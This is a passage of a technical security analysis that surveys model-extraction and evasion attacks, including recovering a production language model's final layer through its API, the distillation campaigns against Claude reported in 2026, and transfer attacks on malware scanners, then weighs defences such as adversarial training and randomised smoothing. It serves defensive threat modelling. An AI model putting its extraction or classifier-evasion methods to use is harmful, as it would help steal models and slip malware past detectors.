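### Recovering one layer of a language model

Attackers can sometimes recover part of a model exactly even when they can't recover all of it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Such a model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, then multiplies the list by a matrix to get one score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and h is much smaller, so the scores can't vary freely. If h were 2 and the vocabulary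 had three entries, every possible set of three scores would lie on the same plane.

An attacker who collects more than h full sets of scores can therefore find h by counting the independent directions they span. These directions also determine the final matrix, apart from a choice of coordinates that the scores can't reveal. The APIs returned only the few highest scores, but they let customers raise the score of any chosen word, which exposed the hidden scores one after another.

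The attack recovered the final matrix of two older OpenAI models for under $20 and showed that h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The researchers also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response.

One layer is a small part of a language model, and the attacker can't run it without the rest. The attack needs an API that exposes many more scores than the model has internal dimensions. The scanner returns one score per file and the X-ray service returns none, so the attack wouldn't work on either.

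### Copying by training

In most practical extraction, the attacker chooses inputs, collects the API's answers, and trains a model on the pairs rather than recovering the original by algebra. They may then use the partly trained copy to choose the next batch of inputs. The method works on any type of model, even if the attacker doesn't know which type it is.

Training adjusts the copy to reduce a penalty for disagreeing with the API. For one file, the usual penalty is

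−[t · ln(c) + (1 − t) · ln(1 − c)]

where t is the API's score for "malicious" and c is the copy's. If the API returns 0.8 and the copy says 0.6, the penalty is 0.592. It is lowest, at 0.500, when the copy also says 0.8. With label-only access, the attacker has to use t = 1, so training pushes the copy towards certainty about a file on which the original had doubts. Scores teach the copy where the original is unsure, which is why they make copying more efficient.

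In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and Pang (2023) ran this kind of attack against services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++, a Chinese provider of face analysis. The tasks were naming the emotion on a face and judging whether a text was positive or negative. They used 80% of each public dataset as queries and tested the copy on the remaining 20%. Fidelity on the face task was as follows.

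| Dataset | Approximate queries | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FER+ | 3,000 | 63.2% | 64.3% | 80.4% |
| RAFDB | 12,000 | 63.5% | 66.8% | 85.0% |
| EXPW | 27,000 | 71.1% | 68.4% | 84.3% |

For RAFDB, the paper's text gives a range from 63.53% for Amazon to 83.98% for Microsoft. Its tables put Microsoft at 84.35% and 85.01%, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. Microsoft had already closed its emotion service, and its figures appear to rest on answers that other researchers recorded between 2020 and 2022, while the Amazon answers date from 2023. Amazon also sorted faces into eight emotions, while the others used seven. The 20-point gap therefore doesn't show that Amazon protected its model better.

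Copies of the text services did better, with fidelity between 84% and 92%. Most of that success came from starting with a public language model, which an attacker can get for free. A copy of Amazon's service that started from RoBERTa reached 79% fidelity, while the same architecture trained from scratch reached 54%. On faces, a public starting model helped only slightly. The choice of architecture mattered little in either task, except that an image model from 2012 did much worse.

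### How fidelity grows with the number of queries

The most useful numbers for an owner show how the Microsoft copy improved on RAFDB as the attacker sent more queries.

| Queries | Fidelity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| 1,024 | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| 4,096 | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| 12,224 | 84.4% | 15.7% |

The attacker gets most of the fidelity from the first few hundred queries and pays heavily for the rest. Halving the disagreement took about 48 times as many queries. These figures roughly fit the formula

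disagreement = C × n^−0.18

where n is the number of queries and C depends on the service. Each tenfold increase in n removes about a third of the remaining disagreement. The exponent comes from one dataset and one service, so an owner can't apply it elsewhere, but they can measure their own by training copies on two or three different numbers of answers.

Cleverer ways of choosing queries helped less than earlier laboratory work had suggested. Liang and colleagues tried three.

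- In semi-supervised learning, the attacker adds images that the API has never seen, and the copy labels these itself. Fidelity rose by about 1 percentage point against Microsoft and nearly 6 against Amazon.
- In active learning, the attacker uses the partly trained copy to pick the most informative inputs. The gain never exceeded 1 point on RAFDB, and small budgets often gave worse results than random choice. On EXPW, random choice was better throughout.
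- With adversarial queries, the attacker sends images crafted to confuse the copy. Fidelity rose by about 5 points on one dataset against Amazon, changed little or fell on another, and mostly fell against Face++.

The evidence on adversarial queries is the weakest. With 2,048 queries to Amazon on RAFDB, the basic attack reached 57% fidelity in the active-learning experiment but only 46% in the adversarial one. The two experiments must have differed in some setting, and the adversarial queries may have been based on a poor copy. Liang and colleagues also state that these queries always improved agreement on adversarial examples, but it fell in several of their results. Agreement on adversarial examples stayed below 24% for every attack they tried, even when the copy matched the API on over 60% of ordinary images. The copies that Jagielski and colleagues made also matched less well on adversarial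 examples, which is why F3 tests altered files.

The choice of query images mattered more than the algorithm used to select them. When trained on KDEF, a set of posed and exaggerated expressions, a copy of Amazon's service matched the original on 78% of other KDEF images but only 34% of RAFDB's more natural ones. A copy of Microsoft's service trained on the large EXPW set did almost as well on RAFDB as one trained on RAFDB itself. An attacker who wants to copy the scanner therefore needs files like those hospitals receive, and public collections probably contain few referral letters, though they have plenty of malware.

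### Whether the providers had defences

Google's emotion service returned one of five descriptions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of numerical scores. To test whether such coarse output protects a model, Liang and colleagues rounded the scores from Amazon and Face++ to the middle of a few wide intervals and repeated the attack. Fidelity fell by 1.7 points on average for Amazon. For Face++, it changed by less than 1 point and rose on two of the four datasets. Rounding this coarse would defeat equation-solving, but training a copy on thousands of answers works almost as well without the lost digits.

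In tests using recorded answers, extraction did not become consistently harder between 2020 and 2022. Against Microsoft, fidelity rose by 5.9 points on FER+ from 2020 to 2021, and by about 1 point or less on the other two face datasets. Against Amazon's text service, it fell by 2.4 points in the first year and 0.2 in the second. Both services changed their answers during this time, and Amazon's labels from 2020 and 2021 agreed on only 83% of the reviews.

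Liang and colleagues attribute the changes to ordinary model updates and suspect that most providers had no specific defence. That is plausible, but a provider could be watching for unusual accounts, a defence that would not be visible in the answers. The recordings also contain only the highest score for each input, so the researchers had to spread the remainder evenly over the other classes.

The newest answers in the study date from 2023, so its percentages aren't a reliable estimate of what a copy of a current service would achieve. The shape of the curve and the importance of suitable inputs are more likely to apply to current services. An owner also can't tell from fidelity alone whether F2 or X2 holds, because both compare the copy with what the attacker could have trained without the API.

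### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Recent accusations that Chinese AI companies distilled competitors' models without permission give some idea of how far an organised attacker will go. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

The first detailed account was *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude (prompts and their responses) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported further campaigns,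 several of them much larger.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
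| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators, citing 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*).

Other US developers have made similar complaints. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has drawn attention to the practice since early 2025, and Google published a report on it earlier in 2026. On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name six companies that they say extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

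All of these accounts come from the accusers. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and information from partners, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the accused companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for US controls on chip exports. The agencies' advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. The list may mix up several versions or periods.

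The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also objected that security agencies were intervening in ordinary commerce. Gokce's *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry attributed Chinese progress to "self-reliance" after a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

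Replies from the companies are harder to find. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-owned Global Times published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who calls the claims an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying recorded exchanges from resellers.

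Even if every count is right, the campaigns copied Claude's capabilities, not the model itself. The accused companies already had their own models and reportedly used Claude's answers to improve them at coding, tool use and reasoning. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies claims that the resulting models give the same answers as Claude or share its mistakes. The companies wanted accuracy and had little use for that kind of agreement, which the extraction literature calls fidelity.

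The number of exchanges also overstates the amount of training material. Anthropic says some companies had Claude grade other models' answers or tidy up existing transcripts, and that Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies. An owner therefore can't treat 151 million exchanges as the number of queries needed to copy a language model.

The account figures are more useful for setting a budget. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account for the whole campaign. An ordinary scanner customer sends that many files in a day and a half. The accused companies may have needed so many accounts because Anthropic kept closing them, but as a result no single account had to look unusually busy. The 500 accounts in F2 are modest by comparison. F2 assumes that a copied malware scanner is worth far less than a frontier language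 model, and its owner should raise the limit if that stops being true.

### An estimate for the file scanner

The scanner's owner should start with the type of model. If the final decision comes from a logistic regression on features that the attacker can compute, exact recovery is plausible and inexpensive, and neither F2 nor F3 would hold. A single decision tree would be similarly exposed. If the scanner adds up the results of several hundred trees, the score no longer identifies one leaf, so the simple version of the tree attack fails. For a neural network, the owner can set aside exact recovery for now and focus on copying by training.

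A rival who wants a better product can afford to have the API label many files. The five million queries in F2 cost $5,000 and the 500 accounts cost $1,000 at $2 each, for a total of 0.12 cents per labelled file. If an analyst who costs $60 an hour spends one minute on each file, a label costs $1, over 800 times as much. Running files automatically in an isolated computer would cost much less than an analyst but probably still more than the API. So the rival has a good reason to copy the model, and $14,000 of the $20,000 budget remains for computing and labour.

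The owner can find out whether the answers would breach F2's 2-point limit by imitating the rival's attack on a small scale. They train one model on public malware, a second on the same malware plus 50,000 of the scanner's answers, and a third on the same malware plus 500,000, then compare all three on next month's files. This costs the owner no query fees. If 500,000 answers add 1.5 points and the gain is still rising, five million will probably breach F2.

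If the attacker is an extortionist who wants the scanner's blind spots, the owner can extrapolate a curve like the one for the Microsoft copy, but measured on the altered malicious files that F3 specifies. Suppose copies trained on 10,000 answers disagree with the scanner on 40% of these files, and copies trained on 100,000 answers disagree on 36%. Ten times as many answers multiplied disagreement by 0.9. If this pattern continues, copies trained on a million answers would disagree on 32.4% of the files. Their fidelity would be 67.6%, which is below the 70% limit in F3.

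That would be too close to tell whether F3 passes. If the larger copies had disagreed on 34% of the files instead of 36%, the same calculation would give a fidelity of 71.1% and F3 would fail. The choice of test files or the random starting point of the training could easily cause a two-point difference. Price doesn't resolve this either, since queries and accounts take up only $1,200 of the attacker's $10,000.

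### An estimate for the X-ray service

At the X-ray service, the small amount of information in each answer limits the attacker more than the price does. A priority is either urgent or routine, so each answer carries at most one bit, and the 55,000 images in X2 yield at most 55,000 bits, or about 7 kilobytes. That is too little to identify one network among all those with millions of parameters. The attacker therefore can't make an exact copy without already knowing most of the model, for instance because the vendor started from a public one and changed little.

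The employee in X1 can send only 200 images. If the service marks one in ten as urgent, the employee gets about 20 urgent examples, which is too few to train much of a copy. Overall fidelity would not reveal this, because a program that labels every image "routine" would still score 90%. The employee would do better to use the model X1 already grants, which was trained on public X-rays, perhaps adjusting it slightly with the 200 answers.

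The hospital in X2 pays no extra fee for its 55,000 answers, because it sends those images anyway. Copying the model is therefore practical for the hospital, but its own radiology reports are still better labels than the model's answers.

| Service and target | Plausible? | Queries | Fees and accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, exact copy of a logistic regression with 10,000 features | Yes | 10,001 | About $10 |
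| Scanner, exact copy of a neural network | Not with current methods | | |
| Scanner, a rival's better product | Yes, if public data alone gives a clearly worse scanner | Up to 5,000,000 | $6,000 |
| Scanner, a copy with the same blind spots | Uncertain until the owner measures the curve | Up to 1,000,000 | $1,200 |
| X-ray service, exact copy | No | | |
| X-ray service, an employee's copy | Hardly | 200 | None |
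| X-ray service, a rival's better product | Feasible but of little use | 55,000 | None beyond the hospital's annual fee |

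## When a copied model makes evasion easier

An extortionist who copies the file scanner wants a model to practise on, so the copy adds little if the extortionist already has something else to practise on. Joud and colleagues state the usual view, that a successful extraction gives the attacker nearly full knowledge of the model and so makes adversarial examples much easier to find. If that were always true, every safety-critical service would need a limit on copying.

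### The attack in two stages

1. The attacker sends inputs to the target and records its answers.
2. The attacker trains a substitute on these pairs, and may use it to choose more inputs to send.
3. The attacker crafts adversarial examples against the substitute, using its gradients.
4. The attacker submits only the finished input to the target.

The first two steps are extraction and the last two are a transfer attack. In the third step, the attacker can discard ten thousand failed versions without the owner seeing any of them. But the attacker has to query the owner's model to build the copy, and some of those queries will be flagged, because a copy of a malware scanner has to learn from malicious files.

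Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, were the first to do this to a remotely hosted neural network whose labels were all they could see. Random noise taught their substitute nothing, so they started with 100 to 150 images of handwritten digits and made new ones from them:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F_y/∂x)

Here y is the label that the target gave image x, F_y is the substitute's score for that label, and λ is a small step. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

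A network hosted by the company MetaMind misjudged 84.24% of the images the researchers crafted this way. With 800 queries to each model, they raised the rate to 96.19% for one hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. The researchers had trained all these models themselves through each company's automated service, so none was a commercial product, and reading digits is one of the easiest tasks in the field. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, the type that Tramèr and colleagues copied exactly with 650 queries.

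Papernot and colleagues trained a copy because they assumed that the attacker had no large set of labelled data. They report no comparison with a substitute trained without the target's outputs, so their results don't show how much copying the target helped. The owner of a malware detector needs that comparison, because labelled malware collections are public.

### When substitutes save queries

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a paper on attacks across different types of model, notes that any model can serve as a substitute if it solves the same problem and the attacker knows its parameters. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, tested this with ten or eleven public image classifiers instead of a copied model. An attack succeeded if it made the target give one particular wrong label without changing any pixel by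 more than 5% of its range. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries per success in brackets.

| Target | One try with an image crafted on the substitutes | Search guided by the substitutes | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 12% | 74% (107) | 88% (44,158) |
| ResNet-101 | 47% | 94% (30) | 89% (32,864) |
| VGG16 | 47% | 91% (37) | 94% (28,875) |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 98% (28) | 91% (34,689) |

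The guided search took the gradient from the substitutes and queried the target only to check progress, while the direct search used 100 queries for each gradient estimate. The best strategy was to start with the substitutes and use the direct search only on images where they failed, which succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

The guided search worked much better with more substitutes. Against ResNet-101, one version succeeded 7% of the time with one substitute and 88% with ten. Adding a close relative of VGG16 to the substitutes raised success against VGG16 from 54% to 85%.

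Juuti and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition API. They altered a photograph of two skiers until the service labelled it as a dog-like mammal, which took about 500 queries and cost $0.60. They estimate that an earlier direct attack on the same photograph needed 20,000 queries, or $26 at the same prices. The comparison covers only one photograph, and Google had changed its model between the two attacks.

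Google's model was also much harder to fool than the laboratory models, for which the guided search typically needed about ten queries. Google had trained it on private data with different labels, so the substitutes' gradients guided the search less well. Part of the gap arose because the researchers queried Google's model at every step, which took at least 40 queries.

### Whether large networks can be copied well enough

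Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, tested whether extraction threatens networks larger than those that read digits. They sent 100,000 general photographs to each of five image classifiers and trained a copy of each on the scores it returned. The copies reached 75% to 97% of the originals' accuracy. The 75% was for a model that grades eye disease, the most similar of the five to the X-ray service.

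The copies did well partly because they and the originals had all started from the same public network. When the originals were smaller networks trained from scratch, the copies reached only 59% of the originals' accuracy on traffic signs, down from 97%, and 73% on a set of animals and vehicles, down from 93%. But according to *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a copy that is itself trained from scratch does better against such models than against ones built on a public network, so training from scratch is not a defence.

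Returning only labels weakened copies of models with hundreds of classes the most. The share fell from 92% to 56% for a 256-class model and from 83% to 77% for the five-class eye model. But it fell from 75% to 57% for a ten-class model, so an owner can't predict the effect from the number of classes alone.

Atli and colleagues conclude that a realistic attacker whose data resembles the clients' can copy such models without detection. They measured the copies' accuracy but did not use the copies for evasion. *Securing Machine Learning* (Atli Tekgül, 2022), a thesis that includes both 2019 papers, calls evasion and extraction serious threats even behind an API. They may well be, but neither 2019 paper tests whether extraction makes evasion easier.

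### Why fidelity on ordinary inputs is a poor guide

Suppose a scanner computes two features of each file, and in ordinary files both are 0 if the file is harmless and 1 if it is malicious. The original model uses only the first feature, while the copy uses only the second, because the two never differed in its training data. The models agree on every ordinary file. If an attacker changes the second feature of a malicious file to 0, the copy labels the file harmless, but the original still labels it malicious.

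An inaccurate copy can also show an attacker how to evade the original. Suppose the first feature can take any value from 0 to 1. The original labels a file malicious when that feature is above 0.5, and the copy does so only above 0.8. They disagree on every file in between, but lowering the feature helps the attacker evade both. The attacker just has to lower it to 0.5 to evade the original, rather than stopping at 0.8, which is enough to evade the copy.

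Transfer depends on whether the two gradients point the same way. Juuti and colleagues cite a finding that the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, reliably predicts transfer. This similarity is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second.

The experiments by Papernot and colleagues fit this explanation. When they replaced the 150 standard digits with 100 they had drawn on a laptop, the substitute's accuracy fell from 81% to 67%, but the share of crafted images that fooled MetaMind's model fell only from 84% to 79%. By contrast, Liang and colleagues saw copies that matched the API on most ordinary images but few adversarial ones.

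For a service with two labels, the transfer rate is the copy's fidelity on the files crafted to evade it. The copy labels all of those files harmless, so it agrees with the original exactly when the attack works. F3 measures fidelity on altered files, which is closer to the transfer rate than fidelity on an ordinary test set, but it could still mislead if the tester altered the files without using the copy.

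Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Black Box* that a copy of an antivirus product can likewise reproduce nearly all of the product's verdicts without having learned which parts of a file determine them. They trained copies of 11 products to learn both the verdicts and the parts that determine them. The copies agreed with the products on 97.43% of verdicts, and attacks guided by the copies succeeded 83.78% of the time on average, far more often than generic methods.

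This is the best recent evidence that copying can help against malware detection. Collecting the data for each product took about 67 queries per malicious file, or roughly eight million in total, which is eight times the query budget of F1 and F3. The study covered only static checks, which examine a file without running it. However, the copies' agreement with the products fell by only 1.59% over seven months.

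### Where secrecy protects decisions

Secrecy does nothing if the attacker can download the model, as Nasr and colleagues could with the file-type model in Gmail.

A substitute trained independently of the target may also be enough for evasion. *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who knows the target's features but never sees its decisions. The attacker trains a substitute on EMBER-2018, a public malware dataset, and alters files until the substitute misclassifies them.

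Such files vary widely in how well they work on real products. In *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), the most successful tool got between 19% and 67% of its files past nine antivirus products. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested files from several tools on the 70 antivirus engines at VirusTotal. Most of the ten leading products resisted well, while some others were highly vulnerable. An owner therefore has to measure how well such files transfer to their own scanner.

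Secrecy protects a model more when outsiders can't reproduce its task, data or features. Google Cloud Vision's private data and labels made it harder to attack but did not prevent attacks. There is less evidence on private features for malware, because substitute models in earlier studies used the same features as the target, as *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) points out. Gmail's secret scrambling of its model's input is an exception, and it did hinder transfer attacks.

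A copy trained on the API's answers might recover some of what the model learned from private data and features, which an independently trained substitute can't. So limiting extraction matters more when a model relies on them. It might also matter more for adversarially trained models, since *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) found that adversarial training can make a model easier to copy with few queries.

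### A decision rule

The owner should estimate what one successful evasion costs by three routes: with a public or independently trained substitute, with a copy, and by direct queries. Safety justifies an extraction requirement only if the copy is clearly the cheapest. For each route,

cost per success = S/N + m/p

where S is the one-off cost of the substitute, N the number of malicious programs the attacker uses it for, m the cost of one attempt and p its chance of success. Direct queries have no one-off cost.

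The comparison is fair only if all three routes use the same programs, tools and labour. Comparing a single public model with a carefully made copy would exaggerate the value of copying, as the rise from 7% to 88% with more substitutes suggests.

### The rule applied to the file scanner

The figures below are invented for illustration. As before, a direct-query campaign involves 1,000 flagged queries and has a 50% chance of success. Public substitutes cost $1,000 to train, and each attempt costs $50 and succeeds 20% of the time. The earlier estimate of $5,000 per success was for an attacker who trains new substitutes for every attempt, but here the attacker reuses them.

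The copy also costs $1,000 to train, plus $20 for 20,000 queries, half of which are flagged. Each attempt costs $50 and succeeds 40% of the time. Replacement accounts cost $2 each, and the table includes the accounts lost while building the copy and in failed attempts.

| When the owner closes an account | Programs | Direct queries | Public substitutes | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | $104 | $1,250 | $1,145 |
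| Never | 100 | $104 | $260 | $135 |
| After 20 flagged files | 1 | $304 | $1,250 | $2,145 |
| After 20 flagged files | 100 | $304 | $260 | $145 |
| After the first flagged file | 1 | $4,104 | $1,258 | $21,148 |
| After the first flagged file | 100 | $4,104 | $268 | $338 |

Using a copy is cheapest in only one of the six cases, where the owner closes accounts after 20 flagged files and the attacker has 100 programs to disguise. Even then, it saves less than half the cost. If attempts with the copy succeeded 20% of the time instead of 40%, the saving would disappear. The strictest rule makes copying much more expensive, because the attacker loses 10,000 accounts while building the copy.

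On these figures, F3 has no safety justification yet. F1 requires each success to cost an attacker about $200,000, and direct queries and public substitutes both cost far less, so preventing copies would leave the hospitals about as exposed as before. The owner should deal with those two routes first and then repeat the comparison. If new defences raised the cost of direct queries to $300,000 and of public substitutes to $250,000, but a copy still reduced it to $30,000, F3 would be essential. The owner could then replace F3's 70% placeholder with the fidelity at which a copy starts to push the cost below $200,000.

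F2 doesn't depend on this comparison, because it protects the owner's revenue. The X-ray service can still do without a secrecy requirement.

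## Remedies that change the model or its answers

The file scanner fails F1 because attacks through direct queries and public substitute models both take too little effort. A model that is harder to fool would make both attacks more difficult. Making the model harder to copy requires different tools, some of which interfere with the tools that make it harder to fool.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defences affect other risks, write the objective as

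min_θ (1/|D|) Σ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D for the training set, y for the correct label of input x, ℓ for the penalty on a wrong answer and ε for the largest change allowed. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, while the owner tries to solve the outer minimization.

The toy logistic model with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5 illustrates the inner step, which finds the attacker's worst change. A malicious file with features (0.5, 0.5) has log-odds of 1.0 and a score of 0.73, so the model catches it. Suppose an attacker can move each feature by up to 0.4. The worst change lowers the first feature and raises the second, which cuts the log-odds by 0.4 × (2 + 1) = 1.2 and the score to 0.45. The penalty rises from 0.31 to 0.80. Ordinary training tries to reduce the penalty of 0.31 on the original file, while adversarial training tries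 to reduce the penalty of 0.80 on the changed one. Smaller weights on the features the attacker can move would help reduce the penalty on the changed file. For a neural network, developers approximate the worst change with several gradient steps. With ten steps per example, training takes roughly eleven times as long.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three need full access to the model, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only its scores. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares RobustBench's 186 models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. In the table, the two accuracy columns describe the most robust model on each benchmark, and the last column averages over all the defended models.

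| Benchmark | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attacks beat the best model on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right, whereas F1 allows 5% for a whole campaign. The comparison is rough, because the attacker in F1 lacks the weights, which makes the attack harder, but can change far more of the input, which makes it easier. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

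The accuracy loss would make F1 hard to meet. If adversarial training made the scanner wrong on one more harmless file in a hundred, it would hold back 100,000 extra files a day, and F1 allows about 1,000 in total. The owner could reduce that number by raising the threshold for "malicious", but more malware would then get through.

Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of change used in training. Training a scanner on tiny changes to its features does little to stop an attacker who appends a megabyte of padding. The owner should replace x + δ with edits that keep a program working, as Demetrio and colleagues did for attacks, and train on files that have been padded, packed or given extra sections. This training will still miss any edits that no one thought to include.

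Developers have often overestimated how robust their defended models are. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the AutoAttack paper retested more than 50 such models and found most to be over 10 percentage points less robust than claimed. One cause is gradient masking, where training makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors. Gradient-based attacks then fail, but a search that uses only the model's scores or labels may still succeed. *Auto-ART* notes that even TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings.

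### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training offers no proof that a different attack would fail. Randomised smoothing does, for changes up to a certain size. The service makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than R can alter that answer, where

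R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, and any other answer has a probability of at most p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the X-ray service uses σ = 0.5 and labels at least 90% of noisy copies "urgent", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R is 0.64. For scale, a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

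More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, using a smoothed model with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they could certify 12% of images, using a model with 44% ordinary accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that the model usually also has to train on noisy images, which lowers its ordinary accuracy and means that a vendor can't simply add smoothing to an existing model.

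Smoothing takes too much computing for the scanner, but is feasible for the X-ray service. *RRISE* (2026) puts the computing time for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours. At that rate, the X-ray service's 6,000 images a day would keep about eight GPUs busy, which a hospital vendor could afford. The scanner handles 10 million files a day at a tenth of a cent each. Even the 2,000 noisy copies per file used in recent work would multiply its computing by 2,000.

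Certificates that take less computation give weaker guarantees. The method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) needs 51 model runs per image instead of 2,000, but it may approve up to 5% of all inputs even though an attacker has changed the answer. This limit is an average, and it assumes that the original images are a random sample of the service's ordinary traffic. The employee in X1 breaks that assumption by picking the patient. Collapsed lungs are also rare enough that the method could wrongly approve all of those cases and stay within the 5%.

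The full certificate also has limits. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that it guarantees a stable answer, which may be wrong. A program that ranks every X-ray as routine would receive a certificate of unlimited radius for each image. An adversarial example can also receive a certificate if the attacker has pushed it far enough into the region where the model gives the wrong answer. Certificates based on the length of a change are also unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image.

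The certificate helps only if the owner can justify a limit on the attacker's change. If an image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker changed it by less than that, the original would have received the same priority. X1 sets no such limit, because it requires only that a radiologist could still recognise the collapsed lung, which allows much larger changes.

Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate more informative than a present one. The X-ray service could mark every uncertified image as urgent. However, in Zargarbashi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary smoothing left about 30% of images uncertified even at a radius of 0.14. If the triage model did no better, this rule would probably mark more than 10% of non-urgent images as urgent, which would exceed X1's limit. The service should also withhold certificates from clients, because an attacker can learn from them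 where not to search.

The calculation itself has a small chance of error because it relies on random samples. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a competing method with exact guarantees, says existing smoothing methods typically keep false certificates below 0.1% but considers even that too many for security-critical uses. The objection has some force here, because at 0.1% each, 200 images would have an 18% chance of producing at least one false certificate. A false certificate does harm only if the priority is also wrong.

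### Input cleaning

A service can also try to remove an attacker's changes before the input reaches the model. It might blur or compress an image, or add noise and then use a generative model to reconstruct a clean version. This requires no change to the classifier and stops attacks that depend on very fine detail.

Cleaning the input does much less against an attacker who knows about it. Suppose the service rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 10. Changing a pixel from 43 to 44 has no effect, because both become 40. But changing it from 43 to 46 makes it round to 50, so the attacker gets a change of ten levels by adding three. Rounding also hides the gradient, because most small changes have no effect, but the attacker can compute gradients as if the cleaning step did nothing and then check the result against the real pipeline.

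In 2018, Athalye and colleagues published attacks that defeated several methods of cleaning or transforming the input. Cohen and colleagues cite these among the attacks that broke many heuristic defences. The scrambling in Gmail held up better against transfer attacks because it depended on a secret key. Ordinary cleaning has no key, and F1 assumes that the attacker knows the defences.

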